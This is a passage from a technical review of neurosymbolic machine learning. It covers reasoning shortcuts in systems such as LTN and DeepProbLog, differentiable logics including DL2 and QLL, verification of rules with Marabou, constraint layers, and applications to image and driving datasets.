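To count shortcuts, let g be the true concepts in an input and α(g) the concepts that the network outputs. The function β applies the rules to a set of concepts and returns the label. The network predicts every training label correctly if

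β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that meet this condition, minus one for the intended map, α(g) = g. The count assumes that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It covers only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always gives the same fully confident output for the same true concepts.

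Four things affect the count:

- **The rules.** If the label is 2A + B for two bits A and B, each combination has its own label and there are no shortcuts. If the label is "A or B", three combinations share the label "true" and the network can confuse them.
- **The training data.** In the example above, adding a 1 beside another 1, with the label 2, removes all three shortcuts.
- **The training objective.** An additional term in the loss can make some of the maps worse than others.
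- **The architecture.** A network that takes both images at once can produce maps that a network for single images can't.

The number of optimal maps can depend heavily on the architecture. If M combinations share a label, a network that takes the whole input at once can map each of them to any of the M, so there are M^M possible maps. The table shows the number of optimal maps, including the intended one, when the training data contains every combination.

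| Task | Whole input at once | Whole input, no two combinations merged | Same network for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 576 | 1 |
| Sum of two digits | 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 × 10⁴⁹ | 1 |

Even when the network processes each bit separately, one shortcut remains for the parity of two bits, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves the parity unchanged. Digit addition has no shortcut when the network processes each image separately, because two pictures of the same digit must add up to twice that digit. The earlier comparison of LTN and DeepProbLog on digit addition used such a network, so high scores required it to identify the digits correctly.

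Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this prediction on three-bit parity and digit addition. For each system, they collected 30 networks that fitted the training labels almost perfectly. When the network took the whole input at once, every LTN run learned a shortcut on both tasks, and 97% of the DeepProbLog runs and 83% of the runs with semantic loss learned one on digit addition. No run learned a shortcut when the network handled each part of the input separately.

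These results concern networks that fit the labels almost perfectly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), also describes a guarantee for finite data. It applies when the same network processes each of k images separately and k copies of one concept never have the same label as k copies of another. Low label error then implies low concept error, but the number of examples needed for a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k.

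A user can check for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an algorithm that determines whether the rules allow only the intended concepts, and another that adds constraints until they do. Checking only whether two concepts can be swapped can miss a shortcut that rotates three. The full check is coNP-complete, so it may take too long on large problems.

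### Correct sums from wrong digits

Handling each image separately doesn't help if the training data leaves out too many combinations. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits (such as 0 + 6 and 4 + 8) and eight with two odd ones (such as 3 + 9).

Every one of these pairs has one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or more. A network can therefore add 5 to each small digit and subtract 5 from each large one. It turns 4 + 8 into 9 + 3, which is still 12. But it turns 1 + 2 into 6 + 7, and so gives 13 instead of 3. This is one of 35 shortcuts, because the equations have six solutions for the even digits and six for the odd ones. (The paper counts seven for each, but solving the equations gives six.)

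The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall. The test used the same kinds of pairs as training.

| System | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |

LTN predicted almost every sum correctly but misclassified almost every digit, so a user who checked only the sums would have no reason to suspect a problem.

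Driving scenes give a less extreme result. The BDD-OIA dataset labels frames from real driving videos with four actions, such as "stop" and "turn left". Rules link the actions to 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "obstacle". Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog on this dataset, because it was the only one of the three systems guaranteed to follow the rules. Trained on action labels alone, it scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The higher concept score shows that the same system could have learned much better concepts, although not every wrong concept is evidence of a shortcut, because real scenes are hard to classify.

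### Do fuzzy and probabilistic systems differ?

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues argue that shortcuts arise however a system implements its reasoning, because the ambiguity lies in the rules and the data. This can be proved for deterministic shortcuts, where the network gives full weight to one value of each concept. LTN, DeepProbLog and semantic loss all agree with classical logic in that case, so a deterministic shortcut that is optimal for one is optimal for all three.

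The systems can differ when a network divides its confidence between solutions. Suppose the rule is "A or B", and the network gives equal weight to "only A" and "only B". The rule holds in both, so its probability is 1, and this mixture is optimal under probabilistic logic. It is not optimal in LTN, which receives only the separate values, 0.5 and 0.5, and combines them with its product operator to get 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. In practice, the difference often disappears because DeepProbLog's independence assumption usually leads to 0.75 as well. With Łukasiewicz operators, the mixture satisfies the rule completely, as in the earlier example of coffee and a publication, so training can stop without settling on either solution.

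The argument is only about which solutions are optimal. The design of a system could still affect which of them training finds.

### Rules and constraints in one matrix

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, propose a design in which each network output corresponds to one statement in a logic program. A vector w lists the truth degrees of all the statements and their negations. The matrix Q has a row for each rule, with a 1 for every condition of that rule. A second matrix, D, links each rule to its conclusion. The truth degrees h of the conclusions are then

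h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w))))

Q(1 − w) adds up how far each rule's conditions fall short of complete truth. Subtracting this total from 1 gives the Łukasiewicz "and" of the conditions. D then adds these values for rules that share a conclusion, and the outer minimum caps the sum at 1.

Constraints go into the same matrix. "Never a and b" becomes the rule "z if a and b and not z", where z is an extra statement with a target value of 0. Suppose a pair of images has the sum 0, and a constraint requires both to show zeros. If the network gives "both images show zeros" a truth degree of 0.3, z gets the value 0.7 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.7) = 1.20. Raising the truth degree to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22.

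Takemura and Inoue tested this method on ordinary digit addition against versions that use other t-norms. The table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly after five passes through 10,000 examples.

| Operator | Digits correct |
|---|---|
| Product | 91.7 |
| Product, computed with logarithms | 90.5 |
| Matrix method | 88.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 87.5 |
| Gödel | 82.9 |

The product t-norm did best, as it did in van Krieken and colleagues' tests, and the Gödel t-norm did worst. The matrix method uses Łukasiewicz operators, so any advantage it has in avoiding shortcuts doesn't come from a better t-norm.

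To test for shortcuts, Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from every picture of a 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, because the rule's condition is then never met.

| System | Rotated 6 not classified as 9 (%) | 6 classified as 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 33.0 | 0.0 |
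| LTN | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 |

NeurASP combines a network with a solver for logic programs. LTN, which is fuzzy, and DeepProbLog, which is probabilistic, both took the shortcut. DeepStochLog is also probabilistic but mostly avoided it, so the results don't divide by whether a system is fuzzy or probabilistic. When the missing digit was 9 instead of 6, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the unlabelled digits, but the matrix method recognised only 65.6%.

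Another test used only four sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), which leave three possible interpretations of the digits 0 to 4. Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2, is enough to determine every digit. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly.

| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
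| NeurASP, rules list the allowed pairs | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general rule for addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

LTN and DeepProbLog apparently failed to fit the training sums at all, so their low scores aren't evidence of reasoning shortcuts as Marconato, Vergari and colleagues define them. Takemura and Inoue conclude that both systems struggle to escape shortcuts, but any network that fits the training sums must score at least about 41%, because the sums 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 determine the digits 0 and 1, which make up that share of the test images. LTN scored 19.1%, which is exactly the share of zeros, as if the network had output 0 for every image.

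No system scored above 41.1% on the original four sums, as the argument about ambiguity predicts. But the missing-digit test shows that a system's design can affect which of several optimal solutions training finds. Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to the direct link between outputs and statements, but acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation. NeurASP has the same kind of link and failed to learn the 6. Takemura and Inoue tested only rules without variables, on images of digits.

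### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. On the 16 pairs of even and odd digits, labels for the digits 4 and 9 are enough in theory, since they leave only one solution to the equations. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues combined these labels with two other remedies, reconstruction and an entropy term. In reconstruction, a second network must redraw the image from the predicted concept and a description of the handwriting style. The entropy term pushes the first network towards using all ten digits equally often.

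| Added to training | LTN: sums | LTN: digits | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 76.3 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| Entropy term | 81.9 | 53.9 | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 98.1 | 0.2 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Labels and entropy term | 98.2 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| All three | 98.1 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

No single remedy was enough, including the labels. This may be because the researchers chose the training settings for their accuracy on sums, which doesn't require correct digits. Semantic loss improved less than the other two systems, and its digit score never rose above 61.5. It predicts sums with a separate network layer, which can learn the right answers from wrong digits.

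Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, and in the worst case a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a variant that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, which it uses as prototypes, classifying new inputs by their similarity to them. This works only if the examples of each concept form a distinct cluster.

Training on several tasks at once uses labels for additional tasks instead of labels for concepts. In the example of a 1 beside a 2, both the product and which digit is larger are needed to identify the digits, because the product rules out 0 and 3 but allows the swap, while knowing which digit is larger rules out the swap but allows 0 and 3. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained LTN on three other pairs of digits. Its score for recognizing digits was 0.0 when it learned from sums, 78.1 when it learned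 from products and 98.3 when it learned from both. It is difficult to find additional tasks that rule out the remaining shortcuts and to collect labels for them.

Reconstruction needs no labels, but it can rule out only shortcuts that merge different concepts. It wouldn't help with the 1 and the 2, because all four solutions keep the two digits distinct. It also needs an extra network, and redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit.

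The user can also add rules. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together prevents a network from outputting "red light" for a pedestrian standing near a green light. But the rule for addition can't be extended in this way.

When shortcuts remain, an ensemble can indicate which concepts are unreliable and most need labels, though it doesn't correct them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a method, bears, that trains several networks to fit the labels with concepts that differ as much as possible. If four networks learn the four solutions for the 1 and the 2, they agree on the sum but disagree on the digits, so the user can see that the digits are unreliable. The system must keep each network's pair of digits together. If it averaged the outputs for each image separately, both images would have a probability of 1/4 for each digit from 0 to 3, and the probability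 of the correct sum would fall from 1 to 1/4. Ensembles of 5 to 10 networks were large enough in practice.

### What this means for interpretability

Supporters of neurosymbolic systems often claim that users can trace a prediction back to concepts they understand. Shortcuts undermine this claim whenever the concepts have no labels of their own. When a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation may be "red light." This accurately describes the system's calculation but not the scene, and users could not detect the mistake from the car's rules or driving record.

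None of these experiments included IBM's LNN. LNN doesn't have this problem if a user enters the basic facts directly. But if a neural network supplies those facts and training uses only labels for the conclusions, the formulas remain readable but their basic statements may not mean what their names suggest.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues reply that shortcuts don't make these systems unusable. If the user needs only accurate predictions that comply with the rules, a network with wrong concepts can do as well as one with the right ones. This defence is reasonable as long as new inputs contain the same combinations as the training data, but it doesn't extend to new combinations, new rules or formal verification. A verifier might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" output is true, but if that output responds to red lights, the proof doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

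## Does a network trained on a rule obey it?

Even if every concept has its intended meaning, training with a rule doesn't ensure that a network obeys it. A loss such as LTN's measures violations on the training examples, and gradient descent reduces these violations but may not eliminate them. The loss doesn't limit what the network does with other inputs. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) points out that the model also can't use the rule to check its predictions after training. LNN keeps its formulas, but training can weaken a formula until nothing follows from it, as happened to the rule about friends of smokers.

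For some purposes this isn't good enough. Konathala and colleagues give the example of software that recommends combinations of medicines and must never include two that are dangerous together. One violation makes the whole recommendation unusable, however accurate the software is on average. Supporters of hard constraints therefore want the network's design to exclude violations.

### Four ways to check a rule

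Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits must give the right answer for an image and for every variation of it in which each pixel changes by at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are four ways to check this rule, from weakest to strongest:

1. Test the network on new images, or on random variations of them.
2. Run an algorithm that searches for variations that break the rule. Finding one disproves the rule for that image, but a failed search proves nothing.
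3. Run a formal verifier, which tries to prove that no variation of a given image breaks the rule.
4. Design the network so that no input can break the rule.

The first two can give opposite impressions of the same network. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary MNIST classifiers without any rule. These classified 97.6% of the test images correctly and obeyed the rule on 94.0% of random variations, but a search found a violation near every test image. Random changes to 784 pixels mostly cancel out, whereas a search can choose changes that all push the classifier towards the same mistake.

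For the third check, they used a verifier called Marabou, which combines linear programming with logical search. It suits networks whose neurons output either their input or zero. Once the verifier fixes which neurons output zero, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region breaks the rule. Each additional neuron can double the number of combinations to check, so this is practical only for small networks. Verified satisfaction is the share of test cases for which the verifier finds a proof.

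### Training on the worst nearby input

Property-driven training includes a search for inputs that violate the rule. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for rules of the form "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network. P sets a lower and an upper limit on each component of x, and Q can be any combination of comparisons between outputs.

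One of their examples comes from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks score five possible actions, and the highest score marks the worst action. If the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower, the action "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. P sets the limits on distance and speed, and Q is the condition that at least one of the other four scores is higher.

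The training loss has two parts:

loss = data loss + λ × largest rule loss in the region

The second part requires a search at every training step:

1. Start from an input in the region and calculate the derivative of the rule loss with respect to the input, not the network's parameters.
2. Move the input in the direction that raises the rule loss. If it leaves the region, return it to the nearest point inside.
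3. Repeat this, typically 20 to 50 times and from several starting points, and keep the worst input.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the data loss on the original example and the rule loss on the worst input.

After training, the developer gives the same rule to a verifier and trains the network again if the proof fails. Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network must do, keeps the two versions of the rule consistent. According to Affeldt and colleagues, it translates a single specification into both a loss function and a query for a verifier. (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used Vehicle for verification but a separate library for training.)

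Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with the rule that no output may change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. Trained without the rule, the network was 99.3% accurate, but the search found violations for all but 0.5% of images. With DL2, the search found no violation for 92.4% of images, and accuracy fell to 97.0%. With a fuzzy logic, the figures were 92.2% and 86.3%.

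Training with a rule reduced accuracy more for a network that steers a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. The rule limited how sharply the network's output could change between similar situations. Without it, the typical error was 3% of the output's range, and the search found a violation in every case. When DL2 was used to train with the rule, the search found no violation in 72% of cases, but the error rose to 15% of the range. With a fuzzy logic, the search found no violation in 94% of cases, and the error rose to 18%. Failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists, and the paper acknowledges that methods based on a loss give almost no formal guarantees.

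### Quantitative Linear Logic

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) both translate a rule into a score that training lowers. They differ mainly in what happens once a rule is satisfied.

| | DL2 | QLL |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ v | max(u − v, 0) | u − v |
| True if the score is | 0 | 0 or less |
| a and b | a + b | (1/p) × log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) |
| a or b | a × b | −(1/p) × log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) |
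| not a | Only by reversing comparisons | −a |
| if a then b | No operator of its own | b − a |

Suppose the correct digit has an output of 5 and the highest-scoring wrong digit has an output of 3. DL2's score for "the wrong digit is no higher" is 0, and it stays at 0 until the wrong digit's output exceeds the correct digit's. A search for a violation that starts from this image therefore has no gradient to follow, even if one is close. QLL's score is −2, and the search can follow it up to a positive value.

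Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues chose QLL's connectives from operations already common in machine learning. The "and" in the table is a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. QLL has a second "and", plain addition, for combining independent statements, but the experiments used the smooth one. The smooth "and" has a parameter p, called the hardness, that sets how closely it approximates the maximum. If A holds with a margin of 1 and B fails by 0.5, their scores are −1 and 0.5. At p = 2, "A and B" has a score of 0.52, and 95% of the gradient goes to B. At p = 5, the score is 0.50, and almost all of the gradient goes to B.

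No "and" can have every desirable property, and the one in QLL is not idempotent, since "A and A" scores (log 2)/p more than A. The smooth "or" has a corresponding error that makes rules look truer than they are. If A and B each fail by 0.1, then at p = 5 "A or B" scores −0.04 and counts as true. The verifier therefore has to check the original rule instead of this score.

Capucci and colleagues, who developed the theory of QLL, criticise DL2's guarantee on similar grounds. Under that guarantee, a rule holds exactly when its score is 0, but training rarely reaches 0, and the guarantee gives no meaning to scores that are low but nonzero. QLL gives such scores a logical meaning, but Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved any bound connecting a low test loss to satisfaction of the original rule.

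### What the verifier could prove

The experiments compared QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics and signal temporal logic (STL), using small networks with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels. Each result is an average over five training runs. The rule's gradient was always half as large as the gradient from the data. The verifier checked a random sample of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case.

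The table shows the results, in percent, for the MNIST rule from the start of this section. The two search columns give the share of test images for which each search found no violation. One search used the same logic as the network's training, and the other used QLL.

| Training | Accuracy | Random variations that obey the rule | Search with own logic | Search with QLL | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
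| No rule | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 |

Networks trained with the fuzzy logics seem to obey the rule very well when the search for violations uses the same logic as training, but the QLL search finds a violation for almost every image. The fuzzy-logic searches were too weak to find these violations. Training used the same weak searches, so it had few violations to correct.

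QLL's advantage is large but uncertain in size. Its 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the runs, and the verifier ran out of time on another 30.0% of cases. On this rule, QLL is also nearly identical to an older method. The rule is an "and" of comparisons between the right class's output y_c and every output y_i. At p = 1, its score is

log(sum over all classes i of e^(y_i − y_c))

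This is the cross-entropy loss. Property-driven training with QLL then becomes standard adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify the worst nearby image correctly. Using p = 5 is the same as multiplying the outputs by 5, computing the loss, and then dividing it by 5. The study didn't include a network trained in the standard way, so this result doesn't show that the logic itself adds anything.

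The clothing and footwear rule is stronger evidence for QLL because it isn't an ordinary classification loss. It applies to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. If a picture shows clothing, the output for the right class must be higher than the output for every kind of footwear. If it shows footwear, the output for the right class must be higher than the output for every kind of clothing. The next table gives verified satisfaction in percent for this and the remaining rules, using the best p for QLL and the best value of the corresponding parameter for STL.

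| Rule | No rule | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0 | Not tested | 31.0 | 28.4 | 97.4 |
| Right class stays highest, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | Not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Right class stays above a threshold, MNIST | 2.0 | Not tested | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Never both of two opposite faces of a die | 12.4 | 11.8–12.9 | 13.5 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
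| Exactly one of two opposite faces | 6.2 | 2.9–5.9 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

On the clothing rule, the verifier ran out of time on 36.6% of the DL2 cases. Even if all of these obeyed the rule, DL2's satisfaction rate would be only 67.6%. QLL's accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 86.9% for DL2 and 87.4% without a rule. QLL's verified satisfaction depends on p and fell to 87.2% at p = 5.

The results table doesn't support the claim by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues that QLL did substantially better than every competitor on every rule. QLL and STL tied on the threshold rule, which contains no connectives, and were practically equal on the first dice rule. On the second dice rule, they differed by four points, which is less than the variation between runs. The dice dataset also has only 272 training images and 68 test images.

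For the first dice rule, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks had exactly the same average accuracy and verified satisfaction as networks trained without a rule, which suggests the rule had almost no effect on their training.

These results are for fuzzy operators in small networks, and the study didn't test the LTN library. The fuzzy logics it tested used R-implications, which have a flat region where the gradient is zero. LTN normally uses the product S-implication, which has no flat region, so LTN might do better, but its loss still wouldn't guarantee that the network obeys the rule.

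A proof is also a strict standard. Capucci and colleagues object that, with a yes-or-no verdict, two almost identical networks can get opposite results if one breaks a rule by a tiny margin.

### Layers that exclude violations

A network's design can guarantee that it obeys some rules, without relying on training. The best method proved the second dice rule for only 14.7% of cases, but a different output layer would satisfy it for every image. This layer could have one softmax for each of the three pairs of opposite faces, and the network would choose the higher output in each pair. Constraint layers extend this idea to more complicated rules.

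Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, set the probability of every forbidden combination of outputs to zero and rescale the rest:

P(y given x) = q(y given x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network gives to the combination y, c is 1 if y obeys the rules and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the allowed combinations. Suppose the rule is that every cat must be an animal, and a network independently gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "animal" a probability of 0.3.

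| Labels | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and animal | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Cat but not animal | 0.42 | 0 |
| Animal but not cat | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The most probable combination used to be the forbidden one, and now it is "neither". Z is 0.58 in this example, so the semantic loss penalty is −ln 0.58. Training with that penalty tends to raise Z, whereas the layer divides by Z for every prediction.

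Ahmed and colleagues compared the two on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rules and, in brackets, the percentage that were exactly right.

| Task | No rules | Semantic loss | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path in a small grid | 7.0 (5.6) | 75.2 (28.5) | 100 (37.6) |
| Ranking types of sushi | 2.7 (1.0) | 69.8 (15.0) | 100 (20.8) |
| Cheapest path on a 12 × 12 map | 56.9 (55.0) | 61.2 (59.4) | 100 (78.2) |

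The guarantee therefore also improved accuracy, unlike in most of the experiments on robustness.

Other layers correct the outputs directly. CCN+ moves each output into the range that the rules allow, given the other outputs. In the example, it could raise "animal" from 0.3 to 0.6, which would change the prediction to "cat and animal". The Disjunctive Refinement Layer does this for numerical outputs. According to *DisjunctiveNet* (2026), it takes the outputs in a fixed order and moves each one to its nearest permitted limit. If a forecast has a minimum of 12 degrees and a maximum of 10, the layer could raise the maximum to 12. It accepts linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", but not quantifiers.

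Konathala and colleagues' layer, CASPER, also handles the variables in order. For each one, it picks the value with the highest output among those the rules still permit, then adjusts the outputs so that this value has the highest of all. If a shape must be yellow but the outputs are 0.3 for yellow and 0.5 and 0.2 for two other colours, CASPER changes them to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. The order of the variables can change the answer. In the cat example, starting with "cat" gives "cat and animal", while starting with "animal" gives "neither". Both answers obey the rule, so the rule can't be used to tell which is right.

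### The cost of a guarantee

Compiling the rules can take too long. When Konathala and colleagues tested the layers on finding a path across a 30 × 30 map, CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer both exceeded the time limit. All of CASPER's paths were valid, compared with 6.4% of the plain network's, but only 12.1% of CASPER's were optimal. In the worst case, CASPER's compilation time grows exponentially with the number of variables that the rules tie together.

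In the same experiments, nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the rules at prediction time, which LTN doesn't do. On the 12 × 12 map, a network trained with CASPER produced only 60.5% valid paths once the researchers removed the layer, slightly fewer than the 62.5% from a network that had never used it. When they added the layer to an ordinary network after training, all of its paths were valid and 78.3% were optimal, almost the same as the 78.7% when the layer was present throughout.

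An output that obeys the rules can still be less accurate than one that breaks them. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares three methods on artificial tasks with rules of varying difficulty: CCN+, a solver that replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one, and a network that predicts the outputs one after another and is not given the rules. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a plain network.

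| Clauses per variable | CCN+ | Solver | Sequential network | Violations by the sequential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 0.0% |

The sequential network learned the rules from the data almost perfectly and was the most accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that its outputs obey them. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest combining it with the solver. For numerical outputs, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer raised the average error by 38% at two clauses per variable, while the solver lowered it by 3%. The layer's compilation timed out on more complex rules. The solver probably did better because it finds the smallest overall correction, whereas both layers correct outputs one at a time.

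### When a soft constraint is the better choice

Every example in these tests satisfied the rules, because the generator repaired or discarded any that didn't. Rules about the real world usually have exceptions. If the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest were a hard constraint, a network that correctly recognised a chair and its parts could never label a leg as a leg. With a soft constraint, the network can learn to identify legs from labelled pictures, despite the rule.

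Contradictory knowledge is worse because no output can satisfy all of it. The facts and rules about the fourteen people and their friends can't all hold, so CASPER's compilation would stop and report the contradiction. LTN finds a compromise that partly satisfies them, which may be more useful if some of the records are wrong.

Constraint layers are also limited in the rules they can express. The semantic probabilistic layer and CASPER accept only propositional rules, and Ahmed and colleagues leave first-order rules for future work. To cover a first-order rule, the user would have to write out every instantiation. This is manageable for the rule that friendship is mutual among 100 people, because a layer can treat each of the 4,950 pairs separately. But the rule that friends of friends are friends has 970,200 instantiations, one for each ordered triple of different people, and they link all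 the pairs together. LTN can evaluate such a rule on a sample of people, and the trained network applies to people who weren't in the training data, though it may break the rule for them.

A layer that corrects the outputs for one input at a time also can't guarantee that similar inputs have similar outputs. The robustness rules require this, so they need both a verifier and training on the nearby input that violates the rule most.

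### A proof covers only the rule as written

None of these methods rules out reasoning shortcuts. As *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) points out, a network can compute a correct final answer from incorrect symbols.

The rule itself can also be wrong, or differ from what its author meant. In the path experiments, Konathala and colleagues' constraint allowed a walk across the map to visit the same square twice. They removed these loops before scoring the paths.

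A misplaced limit can make a verifier check the wrong inputs. The collision rule applies when the other aircraft flies at no more than 60 feet per second, but Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues' translation of the rule into a region of inputs lists 60 as the minimum. A verifier given that region could produce a valid proof about faster aircraft and leave out almost all of the slow ones the rule was meant to cover.

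## Where the rules are used: images, business processes, fairness, control and language models

Researchers can use logical rules to guide a neural network's training, check what a trained network has learned, or restrict its decisions. They have used Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) mainly to guide training. The systems below are research prototypes, and none of the studies documents a deployment.

### Objects and their parts

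According to Rinaldi and Serafini, one of LTN's most common applications is semantic image interpretation, which means identifying the objects in a picture and the relations between them. The rules come from an ontology and limit which classes and relations can occur together. For example, one rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Labeling relations takes a lot of work because a picture with ten objects has 90 ordered pairs, any of which could be a part and its whole, but a rule applies to all 90 without further labels.

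Rinaldi and Serafini write that adding such rules consistently gave better results than training on labels alone. They give no figures, and Serafini co-wrote some of the studies.

### Driving rules

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) added 243 rules to a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. A detector draws a box around each road user or traffic light and chooses from 41 labels that describe what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules forbid using two labels together, such as "red" and "green" for the same traffic light. Others limit which road users can perform an action. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels.

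Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Some of these violations may come from missing labels rather than absurd combinations of labels, because a box with no labels breaks two rules.

*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) turned the same 243 rules into a training loss. Each rule is an "or", such as "not red or not green", so a t-conorm gives its truth degree. The loss is 1 minus the average truth degree over all rules and all candidate boxes. That average is the same as LTN's "for all" with p = 1, although the study didn't use the LTN library.

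Memory was the main obstacle. A direct implementation stores a number for every combination of box, rule and label. For a ten-frame sequence with 550,000 candidate boxes, 200 rules and 50 labels, that is 5.5 billion numbers, or about 20 GiB, and the calculation needs five such arrays. Because most rules mention only two labels, Stoian and colleagues store one number for each box and rule, go through the labels one at a time, and update only the rules that contain the current label. On a graphics card with 24 GiB of memory, this version handled all 243 rules, while the direct one could handle at most 40.

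The table shows the effect on mean average precision, a score out of 100 that covers both the position of the boxes and their labels.

| Share of labels used | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | +1.85 | +1.75 | +0.04 |
| 20% | 26.81 | +3.95 | +2.32 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 31.56 | +1.15 | +2.51 | +0.10 |
| 75% | 33.57 | +0.82 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| 100% | 33.39 | −1.23 | +1.03 | −0.05 |

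The rules helped most when labels were scarce. When Stoian and colleagues used 10% of the labels and also applied the rules to another 10% of the data without labels, the gain rose to as much as 2.75 points. With all the labels, the Gödel version did worse than training without rules. Each figure comes from the model's best pass through the data, judged on the validation videos, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

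This ranking of the operators is nearly the reverse of what van Krieken and colleagues found on handwritten digits, where the product family did best, so an operator that trains well on one task may do little on another. A weaker gradient doesn't obviously explain the difference. If the outputs are 0.8 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", the product operators give the rule derivatives of −0.6 and −0.8, while the Łukasiewicz operators give −1 for both and the Gödel operators give −1 for "green" alone.

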